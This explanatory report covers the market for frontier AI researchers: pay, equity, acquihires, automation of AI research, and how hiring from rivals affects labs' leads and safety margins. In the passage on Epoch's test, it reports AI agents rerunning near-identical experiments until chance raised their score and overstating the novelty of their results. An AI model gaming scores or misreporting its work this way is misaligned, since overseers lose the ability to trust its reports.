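# Competition for AI researchers and its effects on risk-taking and safety

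## Why are AI researchers scarce, and how long will they stay scarce?

Technology companies are competing to hire the small number of people who know how to build the most advanced AI systems. The main bidders are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They offer salaries, shares and access to computing power, and sometimes they pay for part of another company just to get its staff. Some hires do capability work, which makes models more powerful or speeds up their improvement, and others do safety work, which makes models less likely to cause harm.

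The case for worrying about this market runs in four steps:

1. Few people can do the work, so companies bid against each other and pay goes up.
2. Researchers who change employers bring know-how with them, so hiring speeds up rival developers.
3. Companies bidding this hard take more risk. In particular they race, giving up safety for speed because a rival may otherwise get there first.
4. Limits on pay or hiring would therefore make AI development safer.

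Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Pay could soar without making anyone more reckless, and capping pay might not reduce recklessness. Scarcity could also lead to more caution. A researcher's outside option, the best offer they could take elsewhere, sets a minimum on what their employer must pay or concede, so someone with a very good outside option can ask for more caution as well as more money. Both arguments are much weaker if thousands of people can do the job, or if AI systems soon can.

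### The buyers and the work

In a December 2024 interview for The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the data company Databricks, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft as the companies setting market rates. In China, the bidders include ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, along with start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the American rivals as investing in one another, renting from the same cloud providers and hiring from the same small pool of people.

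Companies that hire AI researchers are paying partly for engineering and partly for judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company works, defines engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training, and research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking what to try next. A researcher might test a new mix of training data on a small model, then have to judge whether the gain will hold in a model many times larger. Ideas that pass go into what researchers call the recipe. A Chinese report on the hiring fight, 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, explains the recipe as the size of the model, the proportions of the data, the training route and the tricks that make it all work. Someone then has to lead the large run. The report puts the computing cost of one full experiment on a large model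 at tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over a hundred million, so a mistake can cost more than several researchers' salaries.

Much of this is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and which spreads between companies mainly when people change jobs. A team without it can buy chips and learn by failing, as Databricks did. The company had advertised its 2024 model DBRX as the product of a $10 million training run. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, later said in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* that it had spent about $20 million on the computing cluster, of which only $4 million went into the run that produced the model. The other $16 million went on downtime, false starts and mistakes of inexperience. That figure somewhat overstates the cost of inexperience, because it includes the smaller trial runs that any careful developer makes first. But DBRX was cheap by current standards,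 and the same habits would waste far more money on a frontier model.

Very few employers can give researchers practice in training the largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Labs can also rent it, and Epoch AI's data on who uses the chips show that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Even so, it is rare for one team to have a very large block of computing power that it can spend on training. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to pay for a cutting-edge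 model, which now costs billions of dollars, and three of the five have little to show for the money. A doctoral student can learn the mathematics anywhere, but more or less has to work on a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips to learn how one goes wrong.

Experience leading large training runs may also become outdated, since someone who last led one in 2023 worked at a much smaller scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

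The same figures help explain why employers think the bidding is worth it. If one researcher's idea cuts a $10 billion quarterly bill by 1%, it saves $100 million in three months. Rao told The Verge he guessed that code written by a former colleague, a chip programmer who had gone to OpenAI, had saved $4 billion. That was an offhand estimate by someone who admired the man, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough, because even a small percentage improvement saves a lot of money when the bill is very large.

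### How many people can do it

Nobody has counted these researchers, but The Verge's interviewer suggested to Rao that fewer than 1,000 people could build a new frontier model, and he agreed. Mediafax's *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe* relays a May 2026 Euronews estimate of perhaps a few hundred researchers and technical leaders. For China alone, a recruiter quoted in the Chinese report said that about 200 people could lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A ByteDance recruiter said in the same report that the company's list of core researchers to pursue in 2024 had a few hundred names.

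These estimates are impressions, largely from people in the hiring business, who have some stake in scarcity. They are also for different jobs. Fewer people can lead a pretraining run than can contribute to a frontier model, so the Chinese and worldwide numbers can't be combined. They support only a rough range, from the hundreds to the low thousands, depending on how narrowly one defines the job.

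A wider definition gives a far bigger number. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* measures elite talent by counting researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. There were 25,677 of them in 2025, and in the sample that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. The total was 9,617 in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, so the broad pool grew about 2.7-fold in three years. This measure includes many people who have never worked on a frontier training run, and it misses lab staff whose employers keep their methods secret.

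Together, the two kinds of estimate suggest a shortage of experience more than of talent. Universities are turning out able people quickly. Rao expected the supply of infrastructure engineers, who build and manage the computing systems, to keep growing, but he compared the search for top researchers to looking for another LeBron James. That comparison implies an inborn gift, which would make the shortage permanent. The Databricks story suggests that people can learn the skill if someone pays for their mistakes. In that case, the labs could widen the pool themselves by giving newcomers large training runs to manage, but they have a reason to hold back because newcomers can leave for a rival once trained.

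### Shares, and deals for people

*Equity pay* is pay in shares or options, so its value depends on the value of the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (November 2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 per share in the company's initial public offering. At $74, the middle of that range, 10,000 shares would be worth $740,000, and half that if the share price halved. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. An employee with an option to buy at $20 gains $54 if the share price is $74, and nothing if it is below $20.

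Employees come to own their promised shares gradually, on a *vesting* schedule. If a researcher is promised 40,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after one, she keeps 10,000 and gives up 30,000, which are worth $2.2 million at $74 each. A rival that wants to hire her will usually have to make up the loss. In a much larger case described by Mediafax, Alexandr Wang, whom Meta recruited to lead its new superintelligence division, reportedly received shares worth $100 million to $150 million spread over five years.

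Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no open market for them. In a *tender offer*, the company arranges for staff to sell some of their shares for cash. An engineer with 5,000 vested shares might be allowed to sell 1,000 of them at $74 and receive $74,000 before tax. When Databricks was raising $10 billion in late 2024, almost all of it was for buying vested stock from employees. Rao pointed out that this left existing owners no worse off, since the shares already existed, and that the money would never reach the company's balance sheet. Such a sale removes one reason to leave for a company with listed shares, but it can also make some employees rich enough to quit whenever they like.

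An *acquihire* is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff, sometimes without buying the company. For example, a large company might want 12 researchers who work at a start-up with 60 employees. It hires the 12, pays to license the start-up's technology so that the investors get something back, and leaves the other 48 employees at the start-up. Real deals vary. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and Wang, who ran it, moved to Meta. Google hired the chief executive of Windsurf, a coding start-up, after OpenAI's plan to buy the company fell through. The Verge used this case, among others, to discuss why Google prefers hiring to acquiring.

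### How much of the work AI now does

All of this assumes that companies will keep needing AI researchers. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that its model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported from the same filing that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Since April 2026, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has been worth more than its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

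The multiple of 45 counts "contributions", a term Anthropic did not define in the filing, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. It does not mean that an engineer gets 45 times as much done, because volume is a poor guide to value. A few months earlier, Anthropic had said that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code in the second quarter as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as without it. That would be an enormous gain in any other industry, though Anthropic thought the estimate somewhat high.

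Coding was never the scarcest of an AI researcher's skills, though. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be automated before idea generation, and results since then mostly support that view. Models have improved quickly on one engineering task with a fixed goal and a clear score, in which Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

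AI models have done less well at choosing what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, reports the most direct test. Epoch picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. A summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) adds that Sol's figure could be 35% on a generous reading, but that its method slowed training and seems to have been copied from older ones. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced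 a better score, and both overstated how novel their results were. A skilled person then has to check everything, which also matters for the labour market.

Newer models did better, but the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, had very likely been trained on the paper and got its score by partly rebuilding the method. It still fell short of the original, so carrying out a known idea was also part of the difficulty.

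This comparison covers one method in one field, and it is harsh because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Most human ideas don't, and a fair sample of researchers with the same chips and deadline might also have produced little. Other tests still point the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the question behind an unpublished paper. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In August 2026 the company Prime Intellect set agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best agents closed much of the gap to the human record, but none did so with a fundamentally new method.

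Results from Anthropic, however, suggest that AI can do some of researchers' work. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the performance gap, using roughly $18,000 of computing, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that by September the company was saying Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in January.

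Anthropic also questions whether brilliant choices matter as much as the bidding for researchers implies. It argues that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. If that is right, the labs are paying a premium for something they need only occasionally. Their continued bidding is hard to reconcile with this argument.

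Partial automation could worsen the shortage of top researchers, even while ordinary engineering skill became plentiful. Suppose a researcher who could once oversee two experiments a month can now oversee twenty. Skill at choosing experiments would then be worth far more, since poor choices would waste ten times as much computing power. The pay premium for top researchers would collapse only once models chose experiments about as well as the best people do. It could then collapse fast, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. Anthropic's hiring looks more like the stage before that collapse. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, while Claude was taking over the coding, though that total includes sales and operations and the company's revenue was growing very fast.

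Some researchers told Axios that the time in which their expertise commands a premium is running short, and that they worry about their bargaining power once AI does more of the work of improving AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. A researcher who believes that has about two years to use the option of leaving, whether for money or for safety.

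## How far has competition raised researchers' pay?

How much researchers can raise their pay by threatening to leave depends on what another employer would pay them. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and one researcher can make that computing 1% more productive. That improvement is worth about $100 million a year, so the company could pay the researcher up to that amount without losing money. But if no other company trains large models, it doesn't need to pay that much. The researcher's next best job might be ordinary software engineering at $500,000, in which case the company could offer $600,000 and keep the other $99.4 million.

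If a second company with the same computing budget also wants the researcher, it can offer $1 million and still come out $99 million ahead. The first company then offers $2 million, and neither has a reason to stop until the price is close to $100 million, even though the researcher is no more skilled than before. In an open auction, the winner pays roughly what the runner-up would have paid. If the rival spends only $2 billion a year on computing, the same 1% is worth $20 million to it, and the bidding stops just above $20 million.

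Actual pay should fall well short of these ceilings. Nobody knows in advance who will find the 1%, and a researcher with a one-in-ten chance of finding it is worth $10 million a year on average. If colleagues would have found it three months later anyway, hiring this researcher gained the company a one-time $25 million. Big offers also unsettle existing staff. If a company pays a newcomer $10 million above the going rate and 50 colleagues then demand and get the same, the hire costs an extra $510 million. 华尔街见闻 describes a dinner at which Chinese researchers guessed that a departed colleague had got a 50% raise. When they learned that the colleague's pay had gone from 1 million yuan a year to 3 million, everyone at the table revised their own salary expectations.

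### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign produced the industry's most famous pay figures, most of which are rumours. The firmest figure is the price of the Scale AI deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, but it is a poor measure of what Meta would pay for one person because the money also bought nearly half of the company. Antena 3 reports that large technology companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars that year, and sometimes over a billion, to attract experts from rivals, though these totals combine pay with the price of whole companies.

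Most figures for individual researchers' pay come from people with a stake in them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was losing researchers to Meta at the time and had reason to make its offers sound mercenary. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who left OpenAI for Meta that month, publicly denied getting such a bonus. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Meta does seem to have offered a few people packages in the tens or hundreds of millions, spread over several years and mostly in shares. The $1.5 billion figure depends on generous assumptions about bonuses and Meta's future share price.

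### OpenAI and Anthropic

The numbers are better for whole companies. Berber Jin and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, in an article reposted by Low (2026), used financial data that OpenAI had shown investors to put its stock-based pay at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or about $6 billion across roughly 4,000 employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives the total as 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 14.6% at Google before its listing and an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies. OpenAI's percentage is based on a projection from the summer of 2025, so the true one may differ somewhat. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paid more than seven times as much per employee as Google did in 2003, while NCEO, which publishes on employee ownership, puts the ratio at about 4.5 after inflation. By either estimate, OpenAI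 was paying far more in stock than any comparable company had.

Hale's (2026) *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. With about 5,300 employees, that is at least $1.6 billion a quarter. Calling this cost "wages" is misleading, because $1.2 million a year per person is close to the $1.4 million salary of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most of the cost is shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports a stock expense of $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026, or $1.1 billion a quarter, which would be about two-thirds of the total.

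Anthropic also warned in its filing that immigration limits could "inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees", as quoted in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic presented its mission as an advantage in attracting staff, and warned that competitive pressure or senior departures could pull it away from that mission and damage its culture. A company selling shares has an incentive to say that its culture keeps staff, since keeping them with higher pay would cost shareholders money.

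### Stars, ordinary researchers and everyone else

Averages hide most of the important differences in researchers' pay. The Chinese report breaks pay down by level, which American companies rarely do. The dollar figures below assume seven yuan to the dollar.

| Group in China | Pay | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Over 100 million yuan a year ($14 million) | A few in each company's model team |
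| Well-known senior researchers | Over 10 million yuan a year ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Top new graduates | 5 million yuan a year or more ($700,000) | A few dozen per company |
| Front-line researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan a year ($290,000 to $430,000) | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core teams | 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day ($700 to $860) | Unknown |

The people at the top earn at least 30 times what a front-line researcher does, and a handful of them could raise a company's average pay substantially. Some of this pay is not in cash. A doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance in 2026 on a 6 million yuan package said it included bonuses, company stock options and a separate class of shares tied to Doubao, the company's AI business.

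At Anthropic, the date a person joined has affected their pay more than their job has. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports estimates by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, made when the company listed in November 2026. Hill estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million in equity, up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and 5,100, or 96% of the staff, held more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held $1 million or more, but it counted only vested shares and assumed a lower company value. Both estimates came from models, and Anthropic did not disclose what individuals hold.

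Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 let staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents each. In May 2024 the company advertised for an administrative assistant at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity. Whoever took the job is probably now very rich, although companies weren't bidding against each other for administrative assistants. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, thinks a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 has probably done considerably better than a senior one who joined in early 2026, as Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* relays from CNN.

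Other workers have not shared in these pay rises. OpenAI hires cleaners and security guards through outside firms, and Antena 3 points out that the $1.5 million average very likely did not include these workers.

### One grant, several values

A single equity grant can be described by several very different figures, which news stories often mix up. For example, an engineer might have joined Anthropic in 2024 with options on $1 million of stock.

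The accountants estimate the options' value on the day of the grant, say $600,000, and charge it to the company over the four years of vesting, at $150,000 a year. The charge stays the same however high the share price goes. But a New York Times analysis, reported by Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, estimated that such a grant would, on average, have become about $66 million of stock once vested. On an even schedule, the engineer owns half of that, $33 million, after two years.

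Much less of the grant is available as cash. Anthropic allowed staff other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Selling 10% of the vested half would bring the engineer $3.3 million before tax and the cost of exercising the options. The same grant is valued at $150,000 a year in the accounts, $1 million in the offer letter and $66 million in a headline.

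The amount also depends on when people sell. In a tender offer in April 2026, Anthropic's staff and other selected shareholders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. They got $25.91 a share. Seven months later the company listed at $83 a share and closed its first day at $97.17.

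NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* shows how the often-repeated headline figure of $44 million per Anthropic employee is calculated: 1.77 billion shares under option plus 1.03 billion promised as restricted stock units (shares delivered once set conditions are met), multiplied by $83 and divided by 5,300 people. The shares are worth $232.5 billion in total, or over $270 billion at the first day's closing price, according to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options lowers the total by only about $5 billion. It matters more that many of the shares have not vested, and some employees will leave before theirs do.

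Anthropic's accounts, by contrast, understate pay. Its restricted stock units depended on a listing, so it recorded no expense for them before then. Had it listed on June 30, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once and another $23.7 billion over the following few years. The third-quarter personnel cost therefore leaves out a large part of what Anthropic had promised its staff, and the reported cost will jump in the fourth quarter even if nobody gets a raise.

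### Bidding or rising company value?

Most of the wealth at Anthropic, for executives as well as staff, came from the company's growth rather than from rivals' bids. That $1 million of options was roughly what it took to hire the engineer in 2024. The other $65 million came from the growth of a business that had made only about $41 million in sales in 2023. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, notes that the filing valued the Amodeis' 2025 stock and options at about $13 million, and that they would be worth about $330 million if the company were worth $2 trillion.

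However, a high share price does make researchers more expensive to poach, and would do so even if every company's demand for them stayed the same. A rival that wants our engineer now has to replace $33 million of unvested stock, although Anthropic never offered more than $1 million. Benson told CNN that Anthropic employees know what they would give up by leaving, so few do.

Pay that doesn't depend on a share price is better evidence, and some comes from China. A researcher at a large Chinese company said that an ordinary algorithm researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns in core teams make in two days what the average doctoral intern made in a month two years ago. They are paid by the day, so gains on old stock options don't explain the increase. Comparing the best interns with the average overstates the rise, but a tenfold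 rise would still be large after a sizable correction.

The timing of recent pay rises in China is consistent with two companies bidding against each other. ByteDance used to pay the most for AI talent in China, and over the past year Tencent began hiring aggressively against it. ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025. At the end of that year, ByteDance increased its bonus budget by 35% and raised the pay ceiling at every grade. New graduates take one company's offer to its rival and get a better one, sometimes without an interview. To give candidates less time to shop around, one company pays a signing bonus of three months' salary to people who start within a week, two months' salary to those who start within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks.

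But Chinese AI companies also got a lot of new money in the same period, as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised large sums and Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares. The doubling in ordinary researchers' pay therefore can't be attributed to Tencent alone.

OpenAI's response to Meta is easier to interpret. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* summarises reports that OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to selected researchers and engineers in August 2025, and dropped a rule that made new staff wait six months before any equity vested. The bonuses came about two months after Meta's deal for Scale AI and went to people Meta was trying to hire, whom OpenAI would have had no reason to single out if it had simply been sharing its good fortune.

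As a rougher check, Anthropic's accounts show that its stock expense rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, while headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September. Stock expense per employee therefore nearly tripled. Adding all $2.9 billion of unbooked restricted stock to the 2026 figure would make the increase about 6.6-fold, but this overstates it. Meanwhile, revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Stock pay per employee may therefore have grown more slowly than revenue per employee, or somewhat faster, so there is no clear sign that staff are getting a much larger share of revenue.

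Competition still matters. A company with no rivals could have kept the whole fivefold gain, because its staff would have had nowhere better to go. In the example at the start, the size of the computing budget sets the ceiling on pay, and rival bidders determine how close pay gets to it. Both the ceiling and the bidding have risen. At Anthropic's current rate of spending on computing, a 1% improvement is worth about $400 million a year rather than $100 million. Capital is also plentiful. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $112.4 billion of it in cash at the end of June.

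Bidding between companies probably explains why researchers get such large offers, including the bonuses for people whom rivals want, while rising company value probably explains most of the fortunes. A limit on new offers would do little about the fortunes, since Anthropic's early staff got theirs from offers that looked modest at the time. Properly separating the effect of bidding from that of rising company value would require data on what the same person was offered with and without a rival bidding, and companies keep such offers secret.

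### What the money buys

Some researchers turn down large offers. One at ByteDance regularly refuses offers from a competitor because he thinks its teams are badly organised. The competitor had advertised a senior job that divided one person's time between image understanding and part of a vision model, and he took this as proof that whoever designed the job didn't understand the work. A doctoral student whom two Shanghai start-ups were trying to hire chose the one that could also get him a university post.

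Some of these refusals are still about money. In the report, young Chinese researchers said they wanted "leverage" more than immediate cash, meaning a central role in training a leading model that would raise their pay later. An Anthropic engineer with $33 million of unvested stock who rejects a $20 million offer may be loyal to the mission, but would also lose $13 million by accepting. Tulloch refused Meta's reported offer in the summer of 2025 but joined the company that October.

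Early departures are stronger evidence that researchers care about more than pay, because leaving early is usually expensive. Axios reports that several of the researchers Meta recruited at great expense left quickly, some of them for OpenAI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left amid tensions with Wang. Antena 3 doubts that more money would have resolved those tensions, since each man could expect to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from the company. Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. People rarely tell a reporter that they moved for the money, so these answers probably understate how much pay matters. But a researcher who quits soon after accepting one of the largest offers in the industry is unlikely to be leaving because they need more money.

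Employers can be selective too. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei worries about people joining Anthropic for the money. In November 2026 he told investors that the company had been "very disciplined" about rejecting technically gifted candidates who didn't suit its culture. Anthropic can be this selective partly because its shares have done so well. A company with a weaker record has to offer more, and some of its hires will still soon leave for a competitor, as Meta found.

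## Does hiring from rivals speed up AI development?

When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, it gets the researcher's labour and knowledge, and both companies' teams have to adjust. These three effects push the speed of AI development in different directions.

When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, the industry as a whole does about as much research as before. But the move can spread know-how. If the researcher remembers which training recipe worked, both companies know it afterwards. The move also disrupts work at both companies. Axios points out that research depends on teams that work together for a long time, and that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

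Suppose company B needs six months to build what company A has now, and both work at the same speed. A researcher who knows which of A's recent experiments failed then leaves A for B. B would have spent three of its next six months repeating those failures, so it is now only three months behind. A still has its code, its records and the rest of its staff, so it carries on as before. The move halves A's lead but doesn't change when the world's best model arrives.

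Disruption changes these numbers. If A's team loses a month reorganising, the best model arrives a month late and A's lead shrinks to two months. If B also loses a month while the newcomer settles in, the lead returns to three. Hiring from the leader can therefore help the follower a lot and slightly slow progress at the frontier.

When a trailing company hires from the leader, the frontier itself speeds up only if something more happens, such as the trailing company combining the leader's methods with its own and overtaking it, or the leader racing because its lead has shrunk. Researchers also move towards the leaders. In 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic, according to Axios. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places Google's models a tier below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moves like these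 bring new ideas to the companies in front, so they are more likely to speed up the frontier and lengthen the lead.

### What a lead is worth

A careful developer can delay a release by up to the length of its lead without falling behind. If A wants two extra months to test a model before releasing it, a six-month lead leaves it four months ahead and a three-month lead leaves it one month ahead. A also has to guess how far behind B is, so it might not risk the delay if that would leave it only one month ahead.

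*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that computing power a lab uses for safety can't also be used to advance the frontier. The paper cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A rival that starts six months late and never slows down would finish in month 24, so the leader could work at about 75% of full pace, take nearly 24 months, and still finish first.

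How much computing power this frees for safety depends on how much the pace of development depends on computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that pace rises with the square root of research computing power, so quadrupling that power only doubles the pace. On that assumption, the leader needs 56% of its research computing power to maintain 75% of full pace and can give the other 44% to safety. With a three-month lead, it can spare only 27%. This calculation ignores growth in computing power over the period, and nobody has measured the square-root relationship. But on almost any assumption, a shorter lead leaves less room for caution.

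A long lead helps only if the leader uses it this way, and the leader could instead spend the time building something more dangerous. Researchers also take their knowledge of safety with them when they move. If the researcher who leaves A knows how to catch a model cheating on its tests, B becomes safer and A loses nothing.

### What studies of job moves have found

Most research on how hiring spreads know-how uses patents, because a patent names its inventors and cites the inventions it builds on. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. These engineers built on their old employers' ideas more often than did colleagues who had never worked for those employers. But people tend to continue their own work, so this could happen even if the new colleagues learned nothing.

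Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, matched each patent by an inventor who later changed firms with a similar patent from the same year and technical field. They then compared how often the hiring firm cited the two patents before and after the move. The firm was already citing its future recruit's patents more often before the move, so comparing only later citations would have exaggerated the effect of hiring. After correcting for this, they found that hiring an inventor raised the firm's use of that inventor's earlier ideas by about 202%.

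The increase was from a very low base, with the hiring firm's citations to the average patent rising from 0.014 a year (one every 71 years) to 0.0396 (one every 25 years). Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own patents. Only a third came from inventors who had not worked with the recruit, and recruits' own share stayed large over time. If AI know-how behaves similarly, a company that loses a recruit after a few months loses much of the know-how it paid for.

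These patent figures may understate how much a rival gains by hiring an AI researcher. Anyone can read a patent, but labs keep their training recipes secret, so a rival has fewer other ways to learn what the researcher knows.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored a company highly if it hired from companies that themselves attracted AI workers. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the next year, after they accounted for workforce size and assets. Companies whose score rose sharply were later worth roughly 10% more than similar companies whose score hadn't.

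They also found that hiring became more concentrated while the leading companies changed. The tenth of companies that hired the most AI workers made 56% of all AI hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. In the United States, only about 73% of the most central companies in the AI network kept that status from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers. Followers may have caught up by hiring, but companies may also have risen for other reasons and then hired.

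Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, asked whether companies produce more when they hire from employers with many AI workers. They compared the sales of 3,502 American public companies between 2010 and 2023 with the average share of AI workers at the companies each had hired AI staff from, holding each company's own labour, capital and materials constant. The estimated effect was about 0.5%, which, read as an elasticity, means that doubling that share goes with about 0.35% more sales. This is small, but AI workers made up only about 0.2% of the workforce.

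Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from hiring out of "flat" companies, those with few layers of management. This is less convincing because their measure of flatness mostly reflects company size. They divided the number of employees by the number of management levels, counting at most 12 levels. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and three levels scores 20.

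None of this proves that hiring caused the gains. A company that has just raised a lot of money can hire from the best employers and buy chips in the same year, and its value would rise even if the new staff brought no new knowledge. Li and colleagues say that improving prospects might attract both workers and investors. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work affected their chances of being hired away, so people who move also differ from those who stay.

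Wang and colleagues tried to address this problem by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time. State law affects who can leave but shouldn't depend on how good the hiring company is. The estimated effect stayed positive, which is some evidence that hiring itself helps. But the estimates grew so much that the researchers interpreted only their direction. The main comparison was also between companies in the same industry, which may differ in many other ways.

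Both studies are also far removed from frontier AI development. Walmart and JPMorgan Chase are among the ten most central American companies in Li and colleagues' network, while OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was publicly traded. Neither study subtracts the former employer's losses, so even a proven gain for the hiring company wouldn't show that the industry as a whole had sped up.

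### Meta and ByteDance

Meta is the best-known test. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were a failure. The largest one released scored 18 on a general ability index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. A year later, the new team's first model, Muse Spark, scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By October 2026 Meta had Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google on standard benchmarks.

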